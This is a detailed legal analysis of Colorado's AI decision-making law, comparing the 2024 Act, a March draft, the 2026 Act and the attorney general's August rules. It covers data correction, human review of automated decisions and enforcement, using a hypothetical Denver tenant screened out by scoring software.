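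The AI Policy Working Group's draft does not require correction of "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations," and the legislature kept that exclusion. Some limit like this makes sense, because nobody can show today that a prediction about next year's rent is incorrect. Without a limit, the woman could demand that the manager change her score from 48 to 75 because she considers herself a good tenant. But the exclusion also covers scores that go into the software. If a credit bureau miscalculated her credit score, she can't make the manager correct it. She has to find the wrong fact behind the score, such as a loan recorded as unpaid, and the manager may not have that information. Neither text defines "protected evaluation," though employers will probably use the phrase for performance reviews.

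The draft is broader than both laws in one respect, because it lets people ask for corrections even when the decision was in their favor. For example, a tenant whose application was approved despite an incorrect record could ask the property manager to fix the record before the lease comes up for renewal.

Because the 2026 Act does not count public government records as personal data, the Denver manager might argue that the woman has no right to correct an eviction that appears in a court file. She could answer that no court record shows she was evicted. The data company linked her to the eviction when it put another woman's case in her file. The August draft rules list courts among the sources of personal data that deployers must name, which suggests Attorney General Weiser's office would agree with her.

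### The link to the Colorado Privacy Act

The March draft allows corrections "consistent with section 6-1-1306," the part of the Colorado Privacy Act that gives people rights over their data. That wording could have shut out employees and job applicants, because the Privacy Act excludes them from its definition of a consumer and exempts data that a business keeps as employment records.

Suppose a warehouse uses software to choose which workers to promote, and one worker's file contains a colleague's disciplinary warning. If the worker had asked for a correction, the employer could have argued that section 6-1-1306 gives the worker no rights. The draft expressly counts employees as consumers, so a court might well have sided with the worker, but the employer's argument would have been reasonable.

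For data corrections, the Colorado General Assembly's 2026 Act set aside the Privacy Act's exclusion of employees and applicants, along with three of its exemptions. Those exemptions cover employment records, customer data held by public utilities, and data that governments and public universities hold for noncommercial purposes. As a result, a warehouse worker can now ask for a correction, and so can someone whose benefits a state agency has cut.

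The repair is incomplete. The legislature lifted the exceptions only for the right to request a correction, not for the right to see the data, so an employer could argue that a job applicant who may correct a file has no right to read it. The legislature also left the Privacy Act's exemption for financial institutions in place, which gives a bank some basis for refusing corrections. And it did not mention the size thresholds, which the Denver manager falls far below. The manager must still provide "instructions" for requesting and correcting data, but may have no duty to act on those requests.

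In its August rules, the Colorado Department of Law assumes that every deployer has that duty. This is the sensible reading, since the legislature would hardly have required instructions for a right that most landlords could ignore. The rules also give everyone with an adverse outcome a right to the specific data used in the decision, including the score. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit that works on privacy policy, had urged the department to streamline people's rights under the two laws.

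### Getting the eviction out of the file

Under the August rules, the manager would have to correct the data in its own systems. It could ask the woman for documents if it needed them to judge whether the record was accurate, but it would have to explain why. It could not make her pay for a notarized statement to prove who she is.

If the manager got the data from someone else and has no documentation for it, the woman's word is enough. This matters a lot to people in her position, because it is hard to prove that something never happened. The rules don't specify whether the data company's own report counts as documentation. If it does, the manager can nearly always produce some, and the provision will help few people.

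Correcting the manager's file doesn't correct the data company's. If the company sells background reports on tenants, the woman can dispute the record with it under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, but first she has to know which company to contact. According to Crenshaw, the October interim draft addressed this by requiring a deployer that does not control the relevant data to send the person a list of every third party that does. The deployer must send the list within fifteen days and include the categories of data each third party holds and instructions for contacting it.

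The Chamber of Commerce asked for forty-five days. It also asked for a duty to identify only the direct supplier, as it did for the sources named in notices. A landlord who uses one screening company could easily meet the shorter deadline, but a national lender with dozens of suppliers might struggle. The Chamber also objected to disclosing scores and ranks, which it said could expose how a model works. One person's score reveals very little. A fraud ring or competitor could learn more by collecting thousands of scores with the underlying data, but that risk justifies watching for suspicious requests, not withholding scores from everyone.

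### From a right to appeal to a right to request review

Removing the eviction does not change the refusal. For that, the woman needs a new decision.

The 2024 Act required the manager to let the applicant appeal, and the appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible." The manager could not refuse human review because of its cost. A person can almost always read a rental application, so human review would almost always have been feasible. The condition would have mattered mainly for decisions made in fractions of a second or from data that no human could interpret. Small deployers had the same duty. The manager could refuse an appeal only if it was not in the applicant's best interest, for example because a delay might endanger someone's life.

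The March draft replaces this with a right to "request" meaningful human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable," so a business can consider what a review would cost. The draft does not state that the business must grant a reasonable request. It also requires the notice after a refusal to explain how to request a review "if available," which weakens the right further by suggesting that offering one is optional.

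Under the 2026 Act, the person may request the review and the deployer "shall provide" the opportunity. The Act drops the words "if available" from the notice, which must explain the right and how to use it. It also orders the attorney general to adopt rules on correction and review, which the draft's section on these rights does not do. The Act keeps the limit of commercial reasonableness, but a business must now rely on that limit to refuse a review and can't just choose not to offer reviews.

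The draft improves on the 2024 Act's description of human review. The Act did not define the term, so an employee might have met the requirement by glancing at the score and clicking "confirm".

### Five minutes and a score of 48

Suppose the property manager puts a leasing supervisor in charge of reviews. The supervisor has five minutes per file, and the screen shows the score first.

The supervisor must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The manager can grant that authority in a one-line memo, and the time limit doesn't affect it. The March draft describes the reviewer as a designated individual or role "of the deployer," while the 2026 Act requires only that the deployer designate the person, so a small landlord could probably hire an outside reviewer under the Act.

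The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence." The texts don't define this phrase, but it presumably means pay stubs, references and court records rather than a score derived from them. A reviewer could compare the birth date on an eviction record with the one on an application in five minutes, but would need longer to read two years of rent receipts and telephone a former landlord.

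The training requirement is easy to meet because the statute does not specify what the training must cover or how long it must last. The supervisor also needs enough information to understand what the score is for, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. One page from the software company could cover most of this for every applicant, but the principal factors differ from one applicant to the next, so the supervisor needs a screen that lists them. Without it, the supervisor won't be able to work out in five minutes that an eviction accounts for the score of 48.

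Finally, the reviewer must not "default to the system output." A reviewer can see the score first and agree with it without breaking this requirement. Compliance is hard to prove, because a supervisor who weighs the evidence will often reach the same decision as one who simply trusts the number.

The supervisor could properly review the mistaken eviction because it is a simple case, but a review of a complicated case would probably not meet the definition. Neither the draft nor the Act mentions how long a review should take. The rules Weiser's office adopted in November do mention time, but as evidence of whether a tool is covered.

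### Whether people catch a system's mistakes

The requirement not to default to the output addresses a real problem. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI system. The résumés were of comparable quality, and the candidates' names and group memberships suggested their race. People with no advice or unbiased advice chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favored one race, people favored the same race in up to 90 percent of cases. Some followed biased advice even when they thought it was poor or unimportant.

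*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found better results among professionals. It studied workers who screened calls to a child abuse hotline using a risk score. A technical fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

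The two results are compatible. The hotline workers had experience and information about each family that didn't come from the score, so they had grounds for doubting it. The participants in the hiring experiment had to choose between similar résumés, so the advice could easily decide their choice. Access to primary evidence is therefore probably the most valuable requirement in Colorado's definition, and a reviewer who sees little besides the score is unlikely to correct it.

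Both studies concern people making a decision for the first time, whereas a reviewer in Colorado will also have a complaint to read. An applicant who writes "that eviction isn't mine" gives the reviewer a much clearer place to look than one who can only write that the score seems unfair. A deployer could also lower the risk that the reviewer defers to the score by having the reviewer record a judgment before seeing it, but the August rules do not require this.

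### What the August rules expect of a reviewer

The August rules require an independent reviewer "whenever feasible." An independent reviewer is someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. The more serious the outcome, the more the reviewer must know about the subject. The deployer must train reviewers to be accurate and objective and to understand the information the tool considers. Upper management must not steer the result, and the deployer must protect reviewers from retaliation.

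SIFMA argued that competence and authority should define an adequate review, not organizational separation. A firm with two employees has little room for separation, but the words "whenever feasible" already allow for that. SIFMA's approach would not address two problems in larger firms, where people tend to defend their own decisions and a junior employee will hesitate to reverse the boss.

The Chamber complained that the October version was still more prescriptive than the statute, which it said requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. But the statute also has requirements on primary evidence and information about the tool, and a rule against defaulting to the tool's output. The Chamber's complaint is stronger on steering and retaliation, which the statute doesn't mention, although a reviewer who risks punishment for overriding a decision hardly has the authority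 to override it.

The August draft's ban on using ADMT to assist in the review goes too far, or at least needs rewriting. It would stop a company from using a second model to answer complaints about the first, which is a reasonable goal. But under the statute, the reviewer is supposed to understand the original output, and other parts of the same rule allow for running the tool again.

### Checking the tool or checking the evidence

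Under the August rules, a review is meaningful only if it "could change" the outcome, and the reviewer must decide which kind of review could change it. If the tool seems to have malfunctioned, the reviewer may have it fixed and run again. If the tool lacked important information or used the wrong factors, the reviewer should look at the evidence the person has sent.

The rules give the example of a property company that declines to renew a low-income tenant's lease because software predicts that the tenant won't pay. In one version, the tenant's file lists rental violations but omits that an investigation cleared the tenant of some of them. The software has no record of the investigation, so running it again wouldn't help, and the reviewer must read the tenant's evidence.

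In another version, the file is correct and shows that the tenant had no violations and paid in full and on time, so the prediction makes no sense. The reviewer decides that someone should audit the software. If the company can't fix it, the reviewer must make a new decision based on the tenant's evidence. Starting with that evidence would be quicker, because a landlord who licenses a tool usually can't audit it, and a perfect payment record is easy to read.

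The last example is much less demanding. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout, and software refuses the application. A reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the cut-off, and confirms the refusal without examining any underlying evidence. This is convenient for lenders but hard to reconcile with a statute that requires every reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence. It also means that a shopper whose low score has an unusual explanation, such as identity theft, may need to include that explanation in the request to get more than a check of the software.

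The August rules are stricter when a person has corrected their data. The deployer must repeat the decision-making process with the correct data and send the person the result. In the Denver case, the manager would run the software again without the eviction. If the woman then scored 82, the original reason for refusing her would no longer apply.

### When a review costs too much

The statute does not define "commercially reasonable." Left to themselves, many businesses would probably have decided that reviewing automated refusals defeats the purpose of automating them. The August rules list seven factors to weigh together:

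- the type of review required;
- the magnitude of the harm;
- whether the outcome is reversible;
- the value of reviewing the primary evidence;
- the deployer's size and capacity;
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review;
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The deployer has to prove with specific evidence that a review is not commercially reasonable. If the harm is "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need," the rules presume that a review is reasonable. The deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

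Suppose the Denver manager refuses 1,200 of its 2,000 applicants in a year, and one in ten of them asks for a review. The 120 reviews would take 10 hours at five minutes each, or 90 hours at 45 minutes each. Those 90 hours would cost $3,600 if the reviewer earns $40 an hour, which the manager would struggle to call unreasonable when it has denied the applicants a home. A retailer that rejects 50,000 job applicants would face 5,000 requests at the same rate. Reviewing them for half an hour each would take 2,500 hours, more than one full-time employee works in a year. The retailer could perhaps justify a shorter review for applicants who identify no mistake, and the phrase "to the extent" leaves room for that.

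It is less clear when the presumption applies. The examples treat the loss of a tenant's current home as denial of a basic need. Refusing someone an apartment in a city with many others may not be severe or irreversible, and the rules don't specify whether a job is a basic need. People refused a job or a first apartment may therefore have to rely on the seven factors.

SIFMA supported this treatment of commercial reasonableness, which it said reflected its earlier recommendations. Its support is notable because the factors include the harm to the person as well as the cost to the business. A flexible test suits large financial firms, which can document their reasons for refusing a review. It is harder on small landlords, who must apply seven factors and keep evidence of the result, although their small size is a factor in their favor.

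### Forty-five days

Under the August rules, the deployer has ten days to acknowledge a request for review and forty-five days from receiving it to finish the review and respond. The response must explain what kind of review took place, what the reviewer considered and why they confirmed or overrode the decision; a general description of how the tool works is not enough.

If the woman in Denver asks for a review on February 16, 2027, the manager has until April 2 to answer, which is 77 days after the refusal. The apartment will probably be gone by then, and the statute entitles her to have the decision reconsidered but not to another apartment.

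The August rules try to prevent this by requiring the deployer to stay, or suspend, the adverse outcome "where possible" until the correction or review is complete. SIFMA opposed this requirement. A stay works well when a decision takes away something the person already has, such as a lease, a benefit or a bank account, because the deployer can leave it in place. Suspending a refusal is harder. A lender can't sensibly pay out a loan while it is still deciding whether to grant it, and holding a $1,800 apartment empty for forty-five days would cost the manager $2,700. Limiting the stay to existing benefits and services would remove most of these problems, and a shorter deadline for housing would help people like her more than a stay would.

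AFSA (2026) asked the attorney general for nine to twelve months without enforcement after the final rules. It said lenders could not responsibly hire and train reviewers, give them access to primary evidence and build the tracking systems "in a matter of weeks." The request is fair for details that appeared only in the rules, such as the ten-day acknowledgment, but weaker for the review itself, because the statutory definition of meaningful human review has been public since May.

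## Enforcement by the attorney general

If the property manager in Denver never answers the woman's request for a review, none of the three texts lets her sue over it. She can complain to the attorney general, who alone decides whether to enforce the law. The March draft keeps this arrangement from the 2024 Act, but it changes how a business can avoid a penalty and requires the attorney general to write some of the law's detailed rules.

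### One enforcer

Violating any of the three texts is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against dishonest business conduct. This applies even if the business deceived nobody, as when a landlord forgets to send a required explanation.

The attorney general shares enforcement of most of the Consumer Protection Act with district attorneys, who can also seek civil penalties, and with private plaintiffs. Under Public.Law's copy of *C.R.S. Section 6-1-113*, a person who wins a private suit can recover at least their actual damages. The AI Policy Working Group's proposal, like the 2024 Act, would let only the attorney general enforce its requirements. A Denver district attorney could sue a landlord for advertising an apartment that doesn't exist, but not for failing to disclose the software that rejects applicants.

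All three texts leave people's existing rights in place. If the manager's letter falsely claims that an employee reviewed the application, the woman might be able to sue over the false statement as an ordinary deceptive practice, though a court could see this as a way around the attorney general's exclusive power. The 2024 Act also barred private claims based on a violation under "any other law." The draft and the 2026 Act bar only a "new private right of action," so a tenant's lawyer could at least try to use a missing notice in, for example, a negligence suit.

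### Up to $20,000 per person

The maximum civil penalty is $20,000 per violation, with a separate violation for each consumer or transaction involved, according to the penalty statute as published by Counsel Stack. The money goes to the state's general fund, so a rejected applicant gets none of it.

If the Denver manager used scoring software for a year without posting the public notice, the violation would involve all 2,000 applicants, including those who got a lease, and the maximum penalty would be $40 million. If the manager posted the notice but sent no explanations to the 1,200 people it refused, the maximum would be $24 million. A court is unlikely to impose anything close to these amounts on a local landlord, but they give the attorney general a strong position in settlement talks.

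A 2019 amendment, described in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*, raised the maximum penalty for a violation from $2,000 to $20,000, and from $10,000 to $50,000 if the victim is elderly. The earlier text in LegalFix's *§ 6-1-112. Civil penalties* (2018) also capped the total for a related series of violations at $500,000, which the current text does not. Under the old text, the manager who sent no explanations would have risked $500,000 instead of $24 million.

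### From a defense to a chance to cure

The 2024 Act gave businesses an affirmative defense that could defeat a suit by the attorney general even if they had broken the law. To use it, a business had to prove that it had found and fixed the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or an internal review. It also had to be following a recognized framework for managing AI risks.

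The Colorado General Assembly wrote a stricter framework condition into the defense than into the duty to run a risk program. A risk program could draw on either the NIST framework or the ISO standard, but a business had to follow both to use the defense, unless it followed another framework at least as strict or one the attorney general had designated. Small deployers did not need a risk program, but they still needed a framework to use the defense, so a landlord with ten employees would probably never have qualified.

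The March draft replaces the defense with a cure period. The attorney general must notify a business of an alleged violation before suing, and the business then has ninety days to fix it and describe the fix in writing. A business that knowingly or repeatedly violates the law can lose this chance.

| | 2024 Act | March draft | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to find the violation | The business | The attorney general, who notifies the business | As in the draft |
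| Time to fix it | No limit stated | 90 days after receiving the notice | 60 days after receiving the notice |
| Risk framework | Required | Not required | Not required |
| When the attorney general can skip the notice | Always | For knowing or repeated violations | Also when the attorney general thinks a cure is impossible |
| Effect of a successful fix | Defeats the suit | Rules out civil penalties but not injunctions | Apparently rules out the suit |
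| Expiry | None | None | January 1, 2030 |

The 2024 defense rewarded businesses that looked for problems and didn't help a landlord who fixed a violation only after the attorney general sent a letter. The draft lets that landlord wait for the letter and still avoid a penalty, which is a poor incentive, especially with no required annual software review. But the cure period is far more useful to an ordinary business, because it comes before a lawsuit and doesn't require knowledge of ISO standards.

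The bill that the Colorado General Assembly received on May 1 had already cut the draft's cure period from ninety days to sixty and added the expiry date. It also left out the draft's sentence preserving injunctions after a cure. The 2026 Act allows the attorney general to sue if a business "fails to cure" within sixty days, which suggests that a business that cures a violation in time can't be sued over it, even for an injunction.

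### A notice received on March 1, 2027

A federal court order in the xAI case currently blocks enforcement. Without that order, if the manager received a notice of violation on March 1, 2027, because an applicant never got an explanation, the draft would allow until May 30 to fix the violation. The 2026 Act would allow until April 30.

Losing a month makes little difference to sending one letter, but it matters more to a business that has no procedure for human review and must train people to carry one out. If a consumer lender needs nine months to prepare, as the lenders' trade association claimed, it would miss both deadlines.

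The draft protects a business from penalties only for "that specific violation," so a manager who writes to the one applicant and ignores the other 1,199 has cured one of 1,200 violations. The attorney general might also treat the failure as a repeated violation, which neither text defines, and skip the cure period. If a faulty email template caused all 1,200 failures, the manager's single mistake would count as 1,200 violations under the penalty statute.

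Crenshaw asked the attorney general to clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" refer to systemic or uncorrected noncompliance rather than isolated errors. That clarification would protect a landlord who sends two letters late in a year, but it might not protect one whose faulty template affects every applicant, because that failure is systemic even if unintentional.

From January 1, 2030, the attorney general will be able to sue without first giving a business sixty days to cure the violation. The Act has no rule for a cure period that is still running on that date. A business that receives a notice on December 1, 2029 would expect to have until January 30, 2030, but the provision that grants the sixty days will have expired by then.

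The Colorado General Assembly also required the attorney general to report on enforcement every year, starting in January 2028. The reports must give the number of suits filed and completed, cure periods offered, cure periods that businesses failed to meet, and violations that could not be cured. This requirement expires along with the cure period, so legislators will get only two reports, in 2028 and 2029, to help them judge whether the cure period is worth extending. Enforcement will be harder to follow after the reports end.

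### What a business can still fix after a decision

Neither text defines a cure. Some violations are easy to fix. If the software company failed to supply its list of known limitations, it can write the list and send it to every landlord. A missing explanation is also fairly easy to fix, because the manager can send it late.

Failing to tell people before a decision that software will help make it is harder to fix. The manager can post a notice tomorrow, but it will come too late for people who have already received their decisions. Missing records are sometimes impossible to replace. For example, the manager may never have noted which version of the software scored an applicant, and the software company may no longer know.

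A manager who refused a human review can still carry one out. But as with any other review, the manager does not have to offer the woman another apartment, even if the review shows that rejecting her was wrong.

The 2026 Act lets the attorney general decide whether a cure is possible, so a strict attorney general could declare every missing notice incurable and sue at once. Businesses could reasonably object that nearly every violation is in the past by the time the attorney general hears of it, so this reading would leave the cure period with almost no purpose. It would be fairer to accept a cure if the business corrects its procedure and gives everyone affected whatever is still useful to them. For people rejected without notice, that might include an explanation, a review and an invitation to reapply without a fee.

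### Rules the attorney general must write

The 2024 Act allowed the attorney general to adopt rules on six listed subjects, including developers' documentation, impact assessments and the affirmative defense, but did not require any. Without rules, businesses would have had to work from the statute, which set out most of the duties in some detail.

The March draft requires the attorney general to adopt rules by December 31, 2026, on the explanations people receive after an adverse outcome. The 2026 Act also requires rules on data correction and human review, and moves the deadline to January 1, 2027. Under both, the attorney general may decide whether to adopt other rules, including rules on when a tool "materially influences" a decision.

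The attorney general writes a large part of the law through rules. The requirement to give specific reasons and the seven factors for refusing a review come from the August rules, not the statute. So do the duties of midstream developers, as Byte Back noted.

Rules are easier than a statute to adapt to different industries, and the attorney general's office can correct mistakes in them without waiting for the legislature. But the same office also decides whether a violation can be cured and whom to sue. The main check on its rulemaking is that it must invite written comments, consult consumer advocates, businesses and other regulators, and hold at least one public hearing. The draft had required only a "public convening," which is looser.

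The 2026 Act probably contains a mistake about when these powers begin. Most of the law starts on January 1, 2027, but three provisions of the new part 17 took effect as soon as Polis signed it, so that work on the rules could start. Two are the mandatory rulemaking provisions, and the third is section 6-1-1706(6). In the March draft, subsection (6) contained the power to clarify "materially influences." The enacted law puts that power in subsection (5), and its subsection (6) concerns who can join a lawsuit. If the law is read literally, the optional powers do not exist until January 1, several weeks after Weiser's office adopted rules that depend on them.

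The Colorado Department of Law (2026) cited subsection (5) as authority for the August rules, along with a general power to make rules under the Consumer Protection Act. A court might well accept the general power as enough, but a company that dislikes the presumption about material influence could still challenge the department's authority.

### The dispute over January 1

The October draft of the rules kept the January 1 start date. In a cover letter that Crenshaw quotes, Weiser's office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and to "exercise appropriate discretion" while businesses came into compliance. At the October hearing, tech and banking groups, among others, complained about the schedule and raised possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360.

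The Chamber of Commerce objected that the promise is not binding and that the letter gives no examples of an egregious violation. The first objection is stronger because Weiser leaves office in January, and a successor could ignore the letter without breaking any rule.

The Chamber asked for a twelve-month delay and also suggested a grace period or staged dates. If the attorney general has no power to postpone the duties, the Chamber wanted the office to say so publicly and write the enforcement promise into the rules. This last request is the most practical, because the attorney general can delay extra requirements that exist only in the rules but cannot use a rule to move a date set in the statute. A promise written into the rules could also stay in force after Weiser leaves office, since a successor would have to go through notice, comments and a hearing to repeal it.

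The cure period already gives businesses some extra time. Suppose a landlord refuses an applicant on January 1, 2027 and sends no explanation. The thirty days allowed for sending one end on January 31. Even if the attorney general's notice arrived the next day, February 1, the landlord would have until April 2, 60 days later, to send the explanation. A business that is trying to comply is unlikely to pay a penalty in the first three months.

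The exception for knowing violations makes this less reassuring. A bank that knows it must offer human reviews and knows it won't be ready is arguably violating the law knowingly from the first day. If it told the attorney general so when requesting more time, the request is evidence of that knowledge. Weiser's promise does not clearly help, because the bank's violation could count as intentional. A temporary rule protecting businesses that can show steady progress would address this better than a general delay.

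### $46,190 for the first year

The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the law in the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, assuming that the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 16 hours a week. The bill had no funding when it was introduced. The amount suggests that legislators expected few cases, but it doesn't cap what the department can spend, because the department can also draw on its existing consumer protection staff.

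Sixteen hours a week is little time to read complaints, decide whether each tool materially influenced a decision, write notices of violation and check the cures. Three maximum penalties would bring in more than the appropriation, but that money would go to the general fund. Many violations will also be hard to find, because they consist of failing to give a person something.

### Whether people should be able to sue

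The limited funding is a strong argument for private suits. A right to sue could also address EPIC's concern that deployers will avoid responsibility. A rejected applicant has a personal reason to pursue a case that the attorney general might consider too small, and could win compensation, which a civil penalty doesn't provide. It is also hard to see why a tenant can sue a landlord over a misleading advertisement but not over a hidden score that kept the tenant from getting a home.

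The argument for having only the attorney general enforce the law is that its duties are new, detailed and sometimes unclear. A landlord could honestly misjudge whether a tool is covered and then owe explanations to hundreds of people. If each of them could sue, the landlord might settle even a weak claim because defending it would cost more. Courts could also disagree about what "materially influence" means, while a single enforcer can apply one reading and focus on serious cases.

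Fear of large class actions is a weaker reason to exclude private suits in Colorado than it might be elsewhere, because the Consumer Protection Act's usual damages formula does not apply to class actions. In an individual suit, a rental applicant who received an explanation three weeks late may have lost nothing measurable, and few lawyers would take the case unless the landlord had to pay their fees.

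The legislature could also let district attorneys enforce the law, as they do for other deceptive trade practices. This would add enforcers without exposing a landlord to hundreds of separate plaintiffs. Districts could interpret the law differently, although the attorney general's rules should limit that.
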